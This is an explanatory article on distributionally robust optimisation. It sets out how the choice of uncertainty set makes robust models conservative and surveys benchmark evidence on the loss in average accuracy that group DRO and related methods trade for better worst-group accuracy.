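# Why distributionally robust models can be too conservative, and how the loss in average accuracy can be reduced

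## What does a distributionally robust model optimise, and when is it too conservative?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a prediction model, or more generally makes a decision under uncertainty, by minimising the highest expected loss over a set of data distributions. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples, which works well as long as future data resemble them. DRO is designed for cases where a model may be used on a different mix of patients, customers or photographs from the one it was trained on.

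Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is older than its use in machine learning. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Later researchers took it up partly as a milder form of robust optimisation, which guards against the worst single outcome and can be too cautious for practical use. Critics have since said that DRO can be too cautious as well.

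An experiment with bird photographs shows why someone might want a distributionally robust model. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training images appeared against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a waterbird on land. With ordinary training, the classifier's average accuracy, measured on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, was 97.3%. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest among the four combinations of bird and background, was 60.0%.

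### The two objectives

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of a model and $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ for its loss, a number that grows as the prediction for input $x$ departs from the true label $y$. Given $N$ training examples, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard procedure, solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Every example counts equally, so a group that makes up 1% of the data contributes 1% of the objective. DRO replaces the single average with a maximum over distributions:

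$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set (often called the ambiguity set), which contains the distributions that training protects the model against. For a given $\theta$, the inner maximisation finds the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ on which the model has the highest expected loss. That loss is the model's worst-case risk, and the outer minimisation selects the $\theta$ for which it is lowest.

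*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner picks a model, and the adversary then picks the distribution on which that model does worst. The adversary is hypothetical, and Kuhn and colleagues call its choice, the inner maximisation, "nature's subproblem". Because the adversary moves second, models with different weaknesses face different distributions, and a model's worst-case risk can be lowered only by improving the model where it is weakest.

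The adversary's power depends on $\mathcal{U}$. If the set contains only the training distribution, DRO reduces to ERM. If it contains every distribution, the adversary can put all the probability on the single outcome with the highest loss, and DRO becomes classical robust optimisation.

### Four uncertainty sets

Most uncertainty sets are balls around the empirical distribution $\hat P$, which gives each training example probability $1/N$. The radius $\rho$ is the largest distance from $\hat P$ that the set allows. There are many ways to measure distance. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library of the same name that implements 14 formulations. Four constructions recur throughout the literature.

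An f-divergence ball lets the adversary reweight the training examples. Give example $i$ the weight $w_i$, so that it counts for $w_i/N$ of the total where it used to count for $1/N$. The set is then

$$\mathcal{U}_f = \Big\{ w \ge 0 \;:\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} w_i = 1, \;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} f(w_i) \le \rho \Big\},$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, so that leaving all weights at 1 costs nothing. The choice $f(w) = (w-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence, and $f(w) = w\log w$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Conventions differ, which matters when one compares radii across papers. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, put a factor of one half in front of the chi-square divergence, so a radius of 0.5 in their notation is a radius of 1 here.

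Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from a simpler restriction, a cap on the probability $q_i$ of each example:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{CVaR}} = \Big\{ q \;:\; \sum_i q_i = 1, \;\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha N} \Big\}.$$

The adversary's best reply is greedy. It gives the maximum probability to the example with the highest loss, then to the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. That happens after a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, so the worst-case risk is the mean loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ a single example can count up to ten times its usual share. Levy and colleagues also give the equivalent form

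$$\min_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0) \Big\},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\eta$ is a threshold. In this form the maximisation has disappeared, and only examples whose loss exceeds the threshold influence the model.

Sometimes the designer can name the groups that matter, such as waterbirds on land. If $P_1, \dots, P_m$ are the distributions of $m$ named groups, group DRO uses every mixture of them:

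$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{group}} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0, \;\; \sum_g q_g = 1 \Big\}.$$

The expected loss is linear in the mixture weights $q_g$, so the adversary can maximise it by putting all the weight on one group. The worst-case risk is therefore the highest of the $m$ group losses. There is no radius to set, and a group's size doesn't limit how much weight it can receive, so each of the 56 rare images in the bird data can count about 86 times its usual share. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless chose this set to make the adversary more realistic. They write that a broad divergence ball can lead to "overly pessimistic models" because the adversary may assemble an implausible collection of hard examples, whereas mixtures of groups reflect what the designer already knows about the likely shift. This set requires a group label for every training example.

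The Wasserstein distance works on another principle. One pictures two distributions as two piles of sand and asks for the least cost of reshaping one into the other, where the cost of moving a grain depends on how far it travels. Writing $z$ for an input together with its label, the ball is

$$\mathcal{U}_W = \Big\{ Q \;:\; W(Q, \hat P) \le \rho \Big\}, \qquad W(Q,\hat P) = \min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,\hat z)\sim\gamma}\,[d(z,\hat z)],$$

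where $\gamma$ ranges over all plans for moving the probability mass of $\hat P$ to $Q$, and $d(z,\hat z)$ is the cost of moving one unit from $\hat z$ to $z$.

The Wasserstein ball is the only one of these four sets that allows new examples. CVaR, group DRO on a finite sample, and the chi-square and KL balls only reweight the observed examples. (Some f-divergences, such as total variation, allow new points in their most general form, but Kuhn and colleagues note that the literature mostly uses a restricted version that excludes them.) A Wasserstein adversary can change the pixels of a photograph or the measurements in a patient's record, and depending on the cost function, it can change labels too.

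*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) points out that a KL ball of any radius around a finite sample cannot contain a continuous true distribution, because a continuous distribution gives zero probability to each training point. A large enough Wasserstein ball does contain it. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) gives the same limitation of KL balls as a reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance. This limitation matters less when the expected shift is a change in the mix of subpopulations, because such a shift is a reweighting of the data. Wasserstein balls also allow examples that are not in the training data, but *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) observes that the worst-case perturbations often drift away from realistic data into meaningless noise.

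### A worked example

A case small enough to solve by hand shows what the choice of set does. Suppose that 90% of outcomes are 0 and 10% are 1. The model has no inputs to go on, so it predicts one constant $c$ and incurs the squared loss $(c-y)^2$. The zeros form the majority group and the ones the minority. If a share $q$ of outcomes are ones, the expected loss is

$$L(c, q) = (1-q)\,c^2 + q\,(1-c)^2,$$

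which is lowest at $c = q$.

ERM uses the mixture in the data, $q = 0.1$, and predicts 0.1. Its average loss is 0.09, but its loss on the minority is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Group DRO minimises the larger of $c^2$ and $(1-c)^2$. These are equal at $c = 0.5$, where both groups have a loss of 0.25, so the adversary cannot raise the loss by changing the mixture.

If the minority's weight is capped at 0.3, the adversary raises the share of ones to that cap whenever $c$ is below 0.5, because the ones then have the higher loss. With $q = 0.3$, the prediction that minimises the weighted loss is $c = 0.3$. The average loss on the original data is then $0.9 \times 0.09 + 0.1 \times 0.49 = 0.13$, and the loss on the minority is 0.49. CVaR with $\alpha = 1/3$ gives the same cap because it lets each example count up to three times, and a chi-square ball of radius 4/9 gives it too.

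| Training | Prediction | Average loss (10% ones) | Worst-group loss | Loss at 30% ones | Loss at 50% ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Minority capped at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Group DRO | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) gives a general account of the trade-off in the table. It shows that, for small uncertainty sets, the worst-case risk is approximately the average loss plus a penalty for the spread of the losses, and that the choice of set determines how spread is measured. For a chi-square ball, the penalty is $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the losses. In the example, where $\rho = 4/9$, this formula happens to be exact for the first two models. The ERM prediction has a worst-case risk of $0.09 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.24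 = 0.25$, and the prediction of 0.3 has $0.13 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.12 = 0.21$. The robust model's average loss is 0.04 higher than the ERM model's, but its standard deviation is half as large. At least for small radii, then, a DRO model optimises a weighted combination of average performance and evenness of performance, so we should expect it to lose some average performance.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

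Critics who call DRO too conservative can mean different things. Some mean that the model is less accurate on typical inputs. Others mean that it predicts nearly equal probabilities for all classes. In operations research, the complaint is often that the worst-case risk, which serves as an upper bound on future loss, may be far higher than the loss that actually occurs. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call this bound a certificate and distinguish it from the out-of-sample performance of the decision. The distinction is worth keeping because each of the three faults can occur without the others.

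A model can become less confident without becoming less accurate. In the worked example, if each model answers "1" only when its predicted value exceeds 0.5, the ERM model and the capped model both answer "0" every time and are right in 90% of cases. Their accuracy is the same even though the ERM model gives the outcome 0 a probability of 0.9 and the capped model gives it 0.7, a difference that does change the squared loss. Low confidence also does not necessarily mean that the bound is loose. The group DRO prediction of 0.5 is the least confident prediction possible, yet its worst-case risk of 0.25 is exactly the loss it will incur on any mixture.

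A loose bound can leave the model unchanged. For example, a rule that always answers "0" has a 10% error rate when the minority class makes up 10% of the data. If an adversary may raise that share to 30%, the worst-case error rate rises to 30%, but the rule stays the same. Hu and colleagues proved more generally that, for f-divergence balls with the error rate as the loss, one classifier has a lower worst-case risk than another exactly when it has a lower ordinary error rate, provided the adversary cannot drive its error to 100%. Gotoh and colleagues found something similar in an inventory problem with a Wasserstein ball, where the robustness penalty is the same for every order quantity between the lowest and highest observed demand. Enlarging the ball raises the bound on cost, but the ordinary order quantity remains optimal over a large range of radii. They conclude that this uncertainty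 set may suit the problem badly, which seems right, since it doesn't change how much is ordered over that range.

Average accuracy can also fall without the predictions becoming less confident or the bound becoming loose. Suppose there are 90 majority and 10 minority examples, and two classifiers that always answer with near certainty. Classifier A is right on 89 of the majority and 5 of the minority, or 94% overall. Classifier B is right on 81 and 9, or 90% overall and in each group. Group DRO, applied to error rates, selects B. Average accuracy is four points lower than with A, but B's predictions are just as confident, and the bound is tight because B has an error rate of 10% on every mixture of the two groups.

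In practice the faults sometimes occur together, especially with large Wasserstein balls. In *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019) trained a robust logistic regression on 20 labelled cases from a breast cancer dataset and gradually increased the radius. The model's confidence, the higher of its two class probabilities, fell to 0.5 at a radius much smaller than the distance between the training sample and the test data. The guarantee requires a ball wide enough to contain the test distribution, but with a ball that wide the model could not favour either class. Similarly, in finance, Kuhn and colleagues report a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal that the optimal portfolio spreads the money equally over all assets as the Wasserstein radius grows without limit.

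### When a lower average is an error

Average accuracy is measured on the mixture of groups in the training data. If the mixture will be different in use, a lower average accuracy isn't necessarily a mistake. In the worked example, the ERM prediction has the lowest loss of the three when the share of ones is up to 20%, the capped model is best between 20% and 40%, and group DRO is best above 40%. Someone who expects the minority to grow to half of all cases is therefore better off with group DRO's prediction of 0.5, even though it nearly triples the average loss on the training data.

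Suppose instead that the minority can never exceed 15%. At that share the ERM prediction has an expected loss of 0.13, the capped model 0.15 and group DRO 0.25. Both robust models do worse than ERM even on the least favourable mixture that can occur. They are too conservative because they protect against distributions that will not arise. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) describes the same mechanism in general terms. A large uncertainty set includes many improbable distributions, some of them very pessimistic for the objective, and this makes the decision overly conservative. Only the pessimistic ones do harm, since an improbable distribution has no effect on the decision if the adversary would never choose it.

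Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say that an uncertainty set should be large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude pathological distributions. If the set is a ball, its radius determines the trade-off between these requirements, but a ball of any radius may have the wrong shape for the shift in question.

Gotoh and colleagues respond to the criticism that DRO is too conservative by arguing that researchers mostly judge it by expected cost alone, which cannot show the benefits of caution. They propose also reporting how sensitive each solution is to errors in the assumed distribution, so that readers can see how much robustness was gained for the higher expected cost. Accuracy should likewise be reported alongside a measure of robustness. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*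 (2026) reports both mean and worst-group scores on five tabular benchmarks. Chi-square DRO had a lower mean score than an ordinarily trained neural network (70.0 against 72.1) but a higher worst-group score (47.8 against 44.7). KL DRO scored lower than the ordinary network on both (69.0 and 43.2), so on these averages it lost accuracy without gaining protection. Whether the chi-square model's lower mean score is acceptable depends on the data it will be used on.

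## How much average accuracy do robust models lose in experiments?

On the two most common image benchmarks, group DRO lowers average accuracy by about two to five points and raises worst-group accuracy by about 28 to 42 points. These figures are from comparisons with a well-tuned ordinary model, where the groups are known and the average is weighted by each group's share of the training data. The loss is usually larger when a method must infer the groups. It often disappears, or becomes a gain, when the average weights all groups equally, which is how several recent studies calculate it.

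### Group DRO on three benchmarks

Researchers still compare their results with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who tested ERM and group DRO on three datasets. The first is Waterbirds, the set of bird photographs. The second is CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the model classifies each person's hair as blond or dark. Blond men are the smallest of its four groups, with 1,387 pictures. The third is MultiNLI, which has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the model classifies whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nobody", so a model can do well on average by treating negation as a sign of contradiction. Such a model fails on the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first.

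Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and BERT, a language model, both already trained on other data. They varied the regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. In the standard regime, they trained to convergence with the usual weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the parameters) or none. For strong weight decay, they multiplied the penalty by 10,000 on Waterbirds and by 1,000 on CelebA. For early stopping, they ended training after one pass through the photographs, or three through the sentence pairs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

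| Regime | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Change | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | +0.1 | 60.0 | 76.9 | +16.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | −0.1 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 0.0 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | −0.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 | +0.7 |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | +0.9 | 21.3 | 84.6 | +63.3 |
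| Strong weight decay | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | −2.3 | 37.8 | 86.7 | +48.9 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | −0.6 | 6.7 | 86.0 | +79.3 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | −2.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 | +63.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | −1.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 | +11.7 |

MultiNLI has no row for strong weight decay because heavier penalties left BERT's worst-group accuracy the same or lower.

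In the standard regime, group DRO loses almost no average accuracy, but it also hardly improves worst-group accuracy on two of the three datasets. With either form of stronger regularisation, worst-group accuracy rises a great deal, and the change in average accuracy ranges from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 2.8.

### Why a perfectly fitted network gains so little

A network with enough parameters can classify every training example correctly and push every training loss towards zero. If every loss is zero, the average loss and the highest group loss are both zero, their lowest possible value, so the same network is optimal for both ERM and group DRO.

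This is close to what happened in the standard regime. Both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group on all three datasets, yet on CelebA both classified only 41.1% of test examples in the worst group correctly. The networks fitted the rare training examples without learning features that generalised to new examples of the same kind. Group DRO's objective contains only training losses, so it did not reflect this failure.

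Regularisation stops the network from fitting every training image, so the training method determines which errors remain. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, the ERM model classified 97.6% of the training images correctly but only 35.7% of those in its worst group. The group DRO model reached 97.5% in its worst group. Strong regularisation also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO kept most of this advantage on new images.

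However, the gap didn't close evenly: for the group DRO model with strong weight decay, it was 15.4 points in the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss during training, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$ and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 2$, which worked best on the validation data, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and about 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500. Training therefore starts to focus on small groups before their training loss is the highest.

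On Waterbirds this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA it changed little (86.7% to 87.8% in the worst group, 93.5% to 93.4% on average). The Waterbirds figures suggest that average accuracy falls faster as worst-group accuracy rises. Moving from the standard ERM model to regularised group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 24.6 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.7, whereas the adjustment added another 5.9 points in the worst group and lowered the average by 2.9.

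### Comparing the best version of each method

Comparing group DRO and ERM under the same training regime can overstate group DRO's advantage, because the regularisation that helps group DRO harms ERM. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% in the standard regime to 21.3% with strong weight decay and 6.7% with early stopping. Someone choosing between the methods would want to compare the best version of each.

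Sagawa and colleagues did this by searching over weight decay and stopping time and choosing each model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also included a simple baseline, balanced sampling, which draws training examples from every group with equal probability. It keeps the group weights fixed throughout training, whereas group DRO adjusts them.

| Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, balanced sampling | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, balanced sampling | Worst group, group DRO |
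|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

The worst-group gains here are 27.7, 41.1 and 11.3 points, which fits the improvements of 10 to 40 points that Sagawa and colleagues report. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points. They call these losses small, and in points they are, but the average error rate on Waterbirds more than doubled, from 3.0% to 6.5%. On MultiNLI it rose only from 17.2% to 18.6%.

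Better results on a rare group do little to offset such losses. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so a 27.7-point gain in accuracy on that group adds only 0.3 points to the average.

### Simple balancing as a competitor

Balanced sampling did well on the two photograph datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy by 24.3 points, compared with 27.7 for group DRO, and lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points, compared with 3.5. On CelebA the two methods had the same average accuracy, but group DRO was 5.6 points better in the worst group. On MultiNLI balanced sampling did worse than ERM on both measures. Sagawa and colleagues think it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can avoid this because it shifts weight away from a group once other groups have higher losses.

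The two approaches also perform similarly on images in newer experiments. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with the same recipe for every method. Equal group weights gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%. Group DRO gave 79.7% in their implementation and between 80.6% and 81.4% with the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues. These differences are well within the variation between random seeds.

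Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, kept the features of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and refitted only its last layer. One baseline, which discarded training examples until the groups were equal in size, had a worst-group accuracy of 63.2% on Waterbirds and 75.3% on CelebA. Group DRO on the same layer reached 65.4% and 75.7%. The paper reports only worst-group accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how much average accuracy either method loses.

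*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tested how balancing the training data affects average accuracy. The experiments balanced the classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds, and not the finer groups. Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and a set of online comments, average accuracy was nearly the same whether training repeated examples from the rarer class or gave them more weight. Discarding examples from the common class did worse over the course of training because it left too little data. Retraining the last layer generally gave about the same average accuracy as ERM.

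Results in these studies also depend heavily on the set-up. Octadion and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 51.0% for ERM on Waterbirds, while Hanselle and colleagues report 76.6% with the same architecture. A robust method has far more room to improve on the first model than on the second, so a reported gain is hard to interpret without its baseline.

### Known and unknown groups

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports both measures for ten methods, five of which are enough to show the range. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps an ordinarily trained network and refits its last layer on data with equal group sizes. SSA infers the group labels and then trains robustly on them. Just train twice (JTT) trains an ordinary model, gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again.

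| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.3 | 62.6 | 94.9 | 47.7 |
| Group DRO | Known | 92.7 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 89.3 |
| DFR | Known | 97.0 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 80.7 |
| SSA | Inferred | 92.2 | 89.0 | 92.8 | 89.8 |
| JTT | None | 89.3 | 83.8 | 88.1 | 81.5 |

Group DRO lowers average accuracy by 4.6 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 on CelebA, a little more than in the original experiments. On Waterbirds, DFR's worst-group accuracy is almost as high, but it lowers average accuracy by only 0.3 points, so nearly all of group DRO's loss there can be avoided without changing the architecture. On CelebA, DFR does worse than group DRO on both average and worst-group accuracy.

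JTT loses 8.0 and 6.8 points of average accuracy and protects the worst group less than group DRO does. Its second round of training gives more weight to the examples the first model got wrong, which may not belong to the group of interest. Not knowing the groups doesn't always increase the loss in average accuracy, though, as SSA matches group DRO on CelebA. CVaR training, which doesn't try to identify groups, has lowered average accuracy on CelebA by as much as 12 points.

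Rough group labels can still be useful. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was then 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM.

Errors in the class labels also affect the measurements. In Waterbirds, three landbird species are labeled as waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* corrects these labels and finds that group DRO's average accuracy rises from 92.7% to 94.7% and its worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%. It gives no ERM result on the corrected data, so it is unclear how much of group DRO's loss in average accuracy comes from the label errors.

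### What the average is an average of

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears against its usual background, but in the test set each kind appears equally often against land and water. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this difference by weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data.

Hanselle and colleagues report that group DRO raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 91.0% to 93.1%. Their ERM average is about six points lower than that of Sagawa and colleagues, even though their worst-group accuracy is higher, which suggests that they averaged over the test images without reweighting. If so, their result applies to a population in which misleading backgrounds are common, and it doesn't contradict the earlier losses.

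In the earlier example, classifier A is right on only half of the minority, and classifier B is right on 90% of each group. A's average accuracy is four points higher than B's when the minority share is 10%, but with equal groups A scores 74% and B still scores 90%. They tie when the minority share is about 18%.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports a more extreme case on a benchmark of coloured digits, where average accuracy is 12.9% for ERM and 74.8% for group DRO. The paper defines its average by the group sizes in training, but 12.9% is far worse than guessing on a task with two classes. The colours in the test data presumably point to the wrong class. If so, the 62-point difference measures the benefit of robustness under a shift and doesn't show that robust models keep their average accuracy when there is no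 shift.

### Uncertainty within the groups

Group DRO protects against a change in the mix of groups, but it assumes that the data within each group will have the same distribution in use as in training. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption by placing a Wasserstein ball around each group's distribution. Its algorithm first alters each training example to increase its loss, with a penalty for large changes. It then gives more weight to the groups whose altered examples have the highest losses, and updates the model.

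One experiment used the Adult dataset, where a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The training data contained each education level in equal proportion, while the test data kept the natural proportions. The six groups combined three racial categories with two income classes. ERM had an average accuracy of 54.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 8.2%. Group DRO reached 69.5% and 56.1%, and the new method reached 71.5% and 61.3%. Wasserstein DRO without groups did worse than ERM on both measures, at 51.7% and 2.9%.

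Konti and colleagues write that group DRO's gains usually come at the expense of mean accuracy, yet in this experiment its mean accuracy was almost 15 points above ERM's. This is probably because they average the six groups equally, although white people with lower incomes make up 64% of the data and two of the other groups make up about 1% each. A rule that assigned everyone to the lower income class would be right for 76% of the people in the dataset but would score 50% on this average. ERM's result looks much like what that rule would give. ERM may well be more accurate than group DRO over the whole population, but the study doesn't report that figure.

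The new method beat group DRO by 2.0 points in average accuracy and 5.2 points in worst-group accuracy, but results varied by about as much between random seeds. The advantage was larger when the researchers varied the proportions of people with more and less education in the test data. The new method's worst-group accuracy then stayed between 60% and 63%, while group DRO's was around 40% to 45%.

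A shift within a small group can greatly lower accuracy on that group while barely changing average accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* describes a version of CelebA in which the blond men wear no glasses in the training pictures and all wear them in the test pictures. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original dataset to 59.8% on this version, while its average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%. On the same version, a method that also allows for changes within groups reached 72.1% in the worst group, but its average accuracy was 1.1 points lower than group DRO's.

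### Very small minority groups

The experiments on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI had at least 56 training examples in the smallest group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested corrective methods on nine versions of five image datasets, including tissue samples from breast cancer patients. Eight of the versions had much smaller minority groups, each with eight training images and two validation images, and only 1,000 images in total for training and validation. They first trained a network by ERM from random starting values and then applied each corrective method to it.

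Their average also gives each group equal weight. By this measure, group DRO beat the ERM model in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 17.3 points, and it raised worst-group accuracy in eight. DFR improved the average in eight cases and beat group DRO in four. For DFR, Delzer and Bender had to refit the last layer on images already used to train the network, and they note that this probably made the method less effective.

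These gains can come with large losses on the training mixture, as a calculation from the reported figures shows. In one synthetic dataset, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background agrees with the class in 98% of the training images. The ERM model was right on 97.5% of validation images with this mixture and on 51.1% of test images with equal groups. Group DRO raised the test accuracy to 61.3%, with 50.3% in the worst group. Because the test groups are equal in size, 61.3% is the average of the four group accuracies. Each minority group has an accuracy of at least 50.3%, so the two majority groups can average at most 72.3%. The majority groups are equally large and together form 98% of the training mixture, which means that group DRO's accuracy on that mixture cannot exceed 72%.

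Group DRO thus gained 10 points on one average and lost about 25 or more on the other. The validation figure may be slightly too favourable to ERM, because Delzer and Bender also used those 200 images to choose the model, but that could hardly explain a difference this large. For the tissue images with the strongest false correlation, the same calculation gives a fall from 99.0% to at most 91%. When the rare groups contain only a handful of examples, Group DRO can evidently lose much more average accuracy than it does on the standard benchmarks.

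Choosing a model is also difficult with so few examples. If a group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. In one case, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with labels inferred by an automated analysis of the network. Yet only 20% of the images that the inferred labels assigned to one minority group belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute cases like this mostly to unreliable model selection. On another version of the tissue images, inferred labels instead reduced group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the uncorrected model's 42.1%.

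For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues built a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water. They warn that tuning for the worst group would probably be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data, which is what practitioners normally have.

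## When must protecting the worst case cost average accuracy?

With unlimited data, a robust model must have a higher average loss than the best ordinary model unless some model in the class is optimal for both the average and the worst case. With limited data, ERM only approximates the best ordinary model, so a robust model can have a lower average loss than the model ERM finds.

### What follows from the definitions

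Let $R(\theta)$ be the expected loss of model $\theta$ under the true training distribution, and let $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ be the model in the class for which it is lowest. If $\theta_{\text{rob}}$ is a robust model from the same class, then

$$R(\theta_{\text{rob}}) \ge R(\theta_{\text{avg}}),$$

because no model in the class has a lower $R$ than $\theta_{\text{avg}}$. This needs no assumption about the data, the loss or the uncertainty set. On the population average, robust training can tie with ordinary training but cannot beat it.

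The inequality applies to the loss that training minimises. For classifiers, this is usually a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, and a model with a higher logistic loss can still make fewer errors. The inequality also applies to the average loss over the whole population, whereas ERM minimises the average over a sample.

Protecting against the worst case must increase the average loss unless some model minimises both the average loss and the worst-case risk. This happens, for example, when the same model is best for every distribution in the uncertainty set.

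### When one model can serve every group

In the earlier example with 10% ones, the model had no inputs. Suppose it now receives an input that reveals the group. A flexible model can then predict 0 for one group and 1 for the other, so both groups have zero loss, and ERM and group DRO choose the same model.

A less reliable input, such as a test that is right 90% of the time in each group, gives an intermediate result. True and false positives are equally common (9% of the population each), so ERM predicts 0.5 after a positive test and 0.012 after a negative one. Group DRO predicts 0.9 and 0.1, as if the groups were equally large.

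| Input | Average loss, ERM | Average loss, group DRO | Worst-group loss, ERM | Worst-group loss, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Test that is right 90% of the time | 0.055 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Test that is always right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss in average accuracy from robustness falls from 0.16 to 0.035 and then to zero. Any remaining loss comes from conflicting labels, where cases with the same input have different outcomes. Any prediction for such cases is a compromise, and the best one depends on how common each group is.

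Unpredictable labels don't always create a trade-off between worst-case and average accuracy. Suppose patients with a certain test result have a 30% chance of disease at every hospital. A prediction of 0.3 is then best for any mixture of hospitals. The trade-off appears when the chance differs between hospitals and the model cannot tell which hospital a patient comes from. It also appears when the adversary can reweight individual patients, as with CVaR or a chi-square ball, which lets it make the disease look more common among patients with that result.

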